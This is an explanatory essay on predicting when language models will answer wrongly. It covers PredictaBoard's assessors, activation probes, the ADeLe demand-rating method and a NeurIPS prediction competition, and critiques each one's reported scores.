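The results depended heavily on the choice of assessor. All the best results at 20% tolerance belong to one model, Calme 2.1, a 72-billion-parameter variant of Qwen 2.5 that was right 72.5% of the time. With the l1 regression, its PVR was 0.495 using FastText, 0.374 using OpenAI's embeddings and 0.020 using Word2Vec. OpenAI's embeddings had produced the leading pairs on MMLU-Pro, so a user would have had little reason to pick FastText beforehand. The PVR with FastText and the l1 regression also fell to zero at 10% tolerance. For a user whose questions differ from the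 training data, 0.495 is therefore closer to a lucky best case than to the result they should expect.

The baselines may have transferred so poorly because an assessor trained on exam questions can learn that a model does badly in law or well in biology, but this doesn't help with a puzzle about swapped objects, which belongs to neither subject. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that assessors need more abstract features and more varied training data.

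### Was the model or the assessor at fault?

Pacchiardi and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with the quality of its assessors. Only accurate models had assessors with high AUROCs, though some accurate models had assessors with low ones. For the weak models, no assessor beat a constant estimate on Winkler's score, and assessors using OpenAI's embeddings did much worse than those using simple word counts. For the strong models, assessors using OpenAI's embeddings did best. Pacchiardi and colleagues infer that the weak models are intrinsically hard to predict, and that the richer features led their assessors to overfit, learning chance patterns in the training questions that don't recur in the test.

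Overfitting alone doesn't show that, since more training data or a stronger penalty might fix it. But there is good reason to believe it of the very weakest models. If a model picks letters more or less at random, it succeeds when its letter happens to be right, and an assessor can't foresee this without knowing the answer. The pattern among the most accurate models is harder to interpret, because they are also the ones that were tested with a different procedure.

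The team then looked at individual questions for the August version of GPT-4o paired with the l2 regression. They describe this pair as the best at 20% tolerance, although the May version is ahead in their own figures. They printed the five correct answers with the lowest estimates from the assessor and the five wrong answers with the highest.

The five correct answers are all to long legal questions, for which the assessor estimated a 35% to 39% chance of success. The lowest estimate is for a question about whether an appeal court would overturn the conviction of a Detroit shop owner who took cash to Canada every week without reporting it. The five wrong answers are to short questions. In one, a shop sells two items at $10 each, which cost it $5.25 and $6.50, and the task is to find the ratio in which to buy them for an average markup of 40% of the selling price. GPT-4o got this wrong, although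 the assessor had given it a 97% chance of success. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that these failures ultimately come from the model rather than from unreasonable estimates by the assessor.

The examples can't show how good the estimates are. If an assessor is well calibrated, GPT-4o will correctly answer about 35 of every 100 questions rated 0.35 and miss about three of every 100 rated 0.97. Anyone who searches a large test for surprising outcomes will therefore find some, however good the assessor is. Judging the estimates would require comparing them with GPT-4o's success rate on all the questions given similar estimates.

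In addition, four of the five questions that GPT-4o supposedly got wrong look faulty:

- One asks which expression gives the same total as 3 × (4 × 7), and four of the ten options equal 84.
- One asks for the two basic types of cell, and the options include both "Procaryotic and Eucaryotic" and "Prokaryotic and Eukaryotic".
- One asks which statement about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is not true. Two of the four are false: meiosis makes four cells, not two, and sister chromatids separate in its second stage, not its first.
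- One asks what criterion-related validity is, and several options are acceptable definitions.

GPT-4o may well have chosen a correct option that wasn't the one in the answer key, in which case neither the model nor the assessor was at fault. Only the markup question has a single right answer (two of the cheaper item to three of the more expensive one), and the paper's interpretation of that example is plausible. Even so, an assessor with better information about GPT-4o's arithmetic might have given a lower estimate. The baseline used only the text, and it may have learned little more than that short questions are easier than long legal ones.

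Faulty questions matter most at strict tolerances. If they make up 5% of the questions that look easiest, they can use up the whole error allowance at 5% tolerance, and a better model wouldn't help. An assessor could raise its score by learning to recognise badly written questions, but that gain would have little to do with the model's predictability. The near-zero PVRs at 5% may therefore partly reflect errors in MMLU-Pro. Five hand-picked cases are far too few to show how much, but checking the answer key for the highest-rated failures would be an easy way to find out.

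### Limits and what came of the plans

PredictaBoard scores only correctness and draws on just two datasets. Its baselines are simple, and its newest GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, well before the models that now lead on MMLU-Pro. The low scores therefore show how little a basic text classifier could predict about the models of 2024, not how predictable those models were, let alone current ones.

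Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the release an initial version. They hoped to add more of the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests, assessors that work for several models at once, safety measures and a comparison with human forecasters. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as archived, so anyone who wants to add a recent model has to produce the results themselves.

The paper also says that a leaderboard can be set up and that a competition is forthcoming. There is no public confirmation that the leaderboard was set up or the competition held. As of July 2026, Hernández-Orallo's homepage lists PredictaBoard as a platform and benchmark but mentions no leaderboard or competition.

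A separate contest on the same problem did go ahead. AIMS, a research lab at Stanford, accepted entries until 20 November 2026, according to its *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. The rules, set out in AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, do not mention PredictaBoard. Each team submits one program that predicts the results of many AI systems on benchmarks the organisers keep secret. The program receives the question and facts about the system, such as its name, maker and release date, but cannot run the system on the question. It predicts six times for each system and benchmark, after receiving the outcomes of 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 other questions from that benchmark, and the score is a weighted average of the six Brier scores. PredictaBoard's baselines had far more data in the in-distribution test, where each model had its own assessor, trained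 on a whole split of that model's results. The contest is closer to the BIG-Bench Hard test, where those baselines did worst, except that its programs can learn from a few results on the new benchmark.

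## How to build a better assessor

PredictaBoard's baseline assessors learned from the text of the questions, and little of what they learned carried over to a different dataset. Later assessors that did better use similarly simple classifiers but have better inputs. These inputs can come from inside the model, from ratings of what each question requires, or from a few of the model's results on the new task.

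### Reading the model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation in one of these lists by a fixed weight and adds up the results to predict something about the model, such as whether its answer will be right.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Pacchiardi is one of the co-authors. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a question, then let the model answer and marked the result. The probe needs only two averages: the activations over all questions that the model got right, $\mu_R$, and over those that it got wrong, $\mu_W$. A new question with activations $h$ gets the score

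$$\mathrm{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_R-\mu_W,\quad \mu=\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_R+\mu_W).$$

This measures how far $h$ lies from the midpoint between the two averages, along the line that joins them. A positive score means the question resembles past successes more than past failures. The score isn't a probability, so a user who wants to set the threshold at a chosen success rate has to calibrate the score first.

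The team trained the probes on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them on five other datasets without retraining. They compared the probes with a logistic regression on OpenAI's text embeddings, which is similar to PredictaBoard's leading baselines, and with the confidence each model stated when asked. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text assessor | Stated confidence |
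|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-distribution) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

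The text assessor beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but the probe did better for all six on cities, birth years and arithmetic. The text assessor had apparently learned which trivia topics a model handles badly, and on arithmetic this mostly gave rankings worse than chance. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, however, stated confidence beat the probe on arithmetic, 0.91 to 0.84.

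Probes trained on other datasets performed close to chance on GSM8K. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well there, so the activations contain a signal about maths problems, but in a different direction from the signal for trivia. Directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that each probe had partly learned cues specific to its own dataset. Probes trained on TriviaQA transferred best, probably because its questions are so varied. Pacchiardi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about training data from PredictaBoard's baselines.

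Probes need little data or computation to train. About 160 marked questions were enough for a robust probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540. Fitting took under three minutes on an ordinary processor, though collecting the activations and answers for all the experiments took about 160 hours on graphics processors. Once trained, a probe only requires the model to process the question. The main restriction is access to the model's activations, which means that only the companies that run the leading commercial models could build such an assessor for them.

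### Probes for models that reason at length

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can work for harder problems by training them directly on maths and programming in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They used logistic regression and tried various layers and token positions. For a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's average AUROC on three maths datasets was 0.84, against 0.64 for a regression on word frequencies. The advantage was smaller on programming problems, and for one model word frequencies did slightly better (0.83 against 0.81). The team didn't test whether a probe trained on maths works for code.

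Their most important result concerns GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that can reason with low, medium or high effort. Going from low to high raised its accuracy on maths from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. These AUROCs are less reliable than they look because they average three datasets, one of which (AIME 2025) is a competition paper with only 30 questions. The model got 28 of them right at high effort, so a third of the 0.64 appears to depend on two failures. However, the same trend shows up on 2,975 problems from another maths competition, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

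The correlation for word frequencies also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, so the decline is not limited to probes. A model that rarely fails leaves less variation to predict. Its remaining failures may also depend on reasoning steps that it writes only after the probe takes its reading. Lugoloobi and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which raised the AUROC at high effort to 0.76 but cut the correlation on the competition problems to 0.11, so it is unclear how much of the lost signal a better probe could recover.

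These probes can still save money. With one probe per model, a router can send each question to the model $i$ with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i-\lambda c_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the estimated probability of success, $c_i$ is the model's typical cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Lugoloobi and colleagues had the router choose among two 7-billion-parameter models and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. On the MATH dataset it matched the 92% accuracy of the high setting at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025 it saved 37%, though with only 30 questions that figure is rough. On GSM8K it picked a cheap maths model that was already as accurate as the most expensive option, so anyone who compared average scores could have saved the same money without an assessor.

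Each model's cost is estimated from the length of its output, but every candidate must also read the question before its probe can give an estimate. The extra reading matters little when answers run to thousands of tokens, but more when they are short. Routing is also easier than rejection, because a poor estimate may only send a question to a needlessly expensive model, and the router succeeds if it matches the best model's average. On MATH, matching that average still leaves 8% of answers wrong, which would be too many for a user with a 5% tolerance.

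### Rating what a question demands

An assessor that works for closed models has to rely on the question, but it can use ratings of what the question demands instead of the raw text. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are *atypicality*, which is how unusual the question is, and *volume*, which is how much work it involves. Ratings run from 0 to "5 and above". Level 3, for instance, is meant to indicate that a group of about 1,000 people would very probably include someone who gets the answer right. A classic puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds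 and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how hard it is to guess the answer correctly by chance. The ADeLe collection (for "annotated demand levels") contains these ratings for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each of 15 language models, the team trained a random forest to predict the model's success from a question's 19 numbers.

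They tested the forests on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Nature* under the same title. The average AUROCs there are 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 respectively, each within 0.001 of the 2025 version's. (Two captions in the *Nature* supplement seem to swap the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks.) The table compares the forest with alternatives, including several from that supplement. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

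| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings, by GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All 19 ratings, by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| A single difficulty rating, by GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

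On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model. They outperform it on new benchmarks, where word embeddings do no better than chance. The ratings are also better calibrated. On new benchmarks, the average gap between estimated probabilities and observed success rates was about 0.04 for the ratings, 0.12 for the fine-tuned model and 0.11 for the embeddings.

Some of this accuracy comes from GPT-4o itself rather than the rubrics. When it just rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, that rating predicted success on new benchmarks about as well as the fine-tuned model did. The rubrics also help, because Llama 3.1 8B predicted success on new benchmarks better when it filled in the rubric ratings than when it was fine-tuned to predict success directly. A single forest for all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra input, was about as accurate as separate forests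 and is easier to maintain.

Reasoning models were again harder to predict. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drops to gaps in the training data and a shortage of questions hard enough for strong models to get wrong. They expect wider coverage to bring results on new benchmarks close to those on familiar ones, but they have not yet tested this.

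The forest trains in four seconds on a laptop, while fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. This comparison leaves out the work of rating the questions. A language model has to rate every new question against the rubrics before the forest can make an estimate, and for a short question that could easily take more computation than answering it. The ratings are more worthwhile when several assessors share them, or when a wrong answer would do a lot of harm.

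Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an announcement of the *Nature* paper, reports that the method has about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure seems to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts were right.

### Why ADeLe's scores look so much better than PredictaBoard's

In ADeLe, an assessor using word embeddings reaches 0.81 on familiar tasks, while PredictaBoard's best baselines, with more elaborate embeddings, came near 0.7. The main reason is probably that ADeLe mixes 20 benchmarks of very unequal difficulty, so an assessor can do well by recognising which benchmark a question comes from.

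An assessor can get a high AUROC by learning only the model's average score on each benchmark. Suppose a test draws equally from two benchmarks, and a model gets 90% right on one and 30% on the other. The assessor gives every question the average for its benchmark. Three quarters of the successes come from the easy benchmark, and seven eighths of the failures come from the hard one. A random success gets a higher score than a random failure 66% of the time and the same score 31% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.81, even though the assessor doesn't distinguish between questions within a benchmark. Tests on new benchmarks can have the same problem if they pool questions from several of them.

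PredictaBoard's main test uses only MMLU-Pro, one of ADeLe's 20 benchmarks, so an assessor gains nothing from recognising which benchmark a question comes from. A fair comparison would run both kinds of assessor on the same questions. The *Nature* supplement mentions PredictaBoard as a framework for comparing assessors, "including possibly our own".

The calibration data allow a rough estimate of ADeLe's PVR. On familiar tasks, the forest estimated that GPT-4o had at least a 90% chance of answering correctly on 5,615 questions, or 35% of the total. These estimates were well calibrated, so about 90% or more of those answers must have been right, and a user with a 10% tolerance could have accepted at least a third of the questions. The best GPT-4o pair on MMLU-Pro had a PVR of 22%. ADeLe's figure looks like an improvement, but the mix of easy and hard benchmarks raises it too.

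Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone provide about 70% of the full set's improvement over guessing on familiar tasks and almost 60% on new benchmarks, though they have little to do with the ability that a benchmark is supposed to measure. Much of what an assessor predicts on such a mixture is whether the question is familiar, short or easy to guess. The method will probably predict less well than the averages suggest for a company whose users all ask open-ended questions of similar length. Leaving these three features out lowers the AUROC only slightly, to 0.83 on familiar tasks and 0.73 on new benchmarks, so the other scales either contain much of the same information or make up for its loss.

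### Learning from a few results

A new model has no record of successes and failures for an assessor to learn from. In *100 instances is all you need* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo addressed this by training assessors on information shared across many language models, so that each new model has to answer far fewer questions. In their *Nature* supplement, however, Zhou and colleagues cite this approach among the assessors that extrapolate poorly to new kinds of questions.

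The competition that AIMS set up, which NeurIPS (2026) lists among its official contests, tests the harder case in which the benchmark is new as well. Programs may choose which of the 31 outcomes to see. Questions arrive one at a time in random order, and the program either reveals the outcome or permanently skips the question. The organisers split each benchmark's questions in half and score predictions only on the half whose outcomes they never reveal.

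The final score is a weighted average of the six Brier scores. The first and last each have a weight of 0.1, and the four in between each have a weight of 0.2. In an invented example from the rules, a program's Brier score improves from 0.22 with no outcomes to 0.09 with 31 outcomes, and its final score is 0.14. A program that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

A program can do much better than 0.25 without distinguishing between questions at all. If a system succeeds on 80% of a benchmark and the program always predicts the average of the $n$ outcomes it has seen, its expected Brier score is

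$$0.8\times 0.2\times\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

or about 0.18 after seven outcomes and 0.165 after 31. It can never get below 0.16 this way. Further progress requires knowing which questions are harder for the system, and 31 outcomes are too few to learn that from scratch. A program has to bring this knowledge from other benchmarks. The rules allow it to use pretrained language models, so it could rate questions much as ADeLe does. It can't use probes, because it may not run the system itself.

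The results should show how much of the winning programs' success comes from estimating the average and how much from telling questions apart. A PredictaBoard user needs an assessor that can tell questions apart, since knowing the average does not improve the PVR. Even so, a few marked answers could help with the poor calibration that the baselines showed on BIG-Bench Hard. An operator who moves to a new kind of question could mark 30 answers by hand and shift the assessor's estimates to match. The ranking would not change, but thresholds would be closer to their stated meaning.

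### What no assessor can predict

Even an ideal assessor will miss some failures. The clearest cause is random sampling: many language models pick each token partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If $p_i$ is the true chance of success on question $i$, the lowest possible Brier score is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. This floor can be estimated by running the model several times per question, and the gap between it and the assessor's score is how much a better assessor could still improve.

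Operators can reduce the randomness by always taking the most probable token or by using the majority answer from several runs. This doesn't always make failures easier to predict. In tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, switching from the most probable answer to the majority answer from five runs lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but raised it from 0.68 to 0.85 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B.

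Lucky guesses also limit how well an assessor can do, and they probably account for some of PredictaBoard's poor results on its weakest models. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 70% of a set of ten-option questions and picks at random on the rest. An assessor that predicted exactly which questions the model would guess on, but not which guesses would succeed, would have an AUROC of 0.98. If the model could work out only 10% of the answers, almost half of its successes would be luck, and the same assessor's AUROC would be 0.76.

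Grading errors, like the faulty questions in MMLU-Pro, lower an assessor's measured score without making the model less predictable. Zhou and colleagues note that mistakes by their automatic graders, and by the language model that rates the questions, make ADeLe's predictive power look lower than it is.

They also count memorised test questions and sensitivity to wording as irreducible. That seems too pessimistic, because a different kind of assessor may be able to handle both. ADeLe usually gives two phrasings of a question the same ratings, so it can't tell them apart, but a probe uses activations that depend on the exact words. An assessor with access to the training data could check whether a question appears in it.

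### Predicting the failures of agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so small risks add up. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of success, and a single mistake ruins the result, the agent succeeds 54% of the time. Even a perfect estimate of that chance, made at the start, would predict the outcome only slightly better than a coin toss. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, which improves the odds but makes the outcome depend on events that nobody can observe beforehand.

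ADeLe offers limited evidence here, since Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of its benchmarks involve interaction or adapting to new circumstances. The AIMS contest includes agents among the systems to predict. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to its tools, and the contest counts the same model in two harnesses as two systems. An assessor trained on a model's exam answers has no information about the harness, so it can't be expected to predict how the agent will perform.

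For long tasks, it may make more sense to update the estimate as the work proceeds. As a step towards this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest applying probes at several points during a model's reasoning. Such an assessor would no longer be anticipative, so PredictaBoard's current rules would exclude it. But an operator who learns after five minutes that a three-hour job is likely to fail can still stop it before it uses up the remaining time or does something hard to undo.
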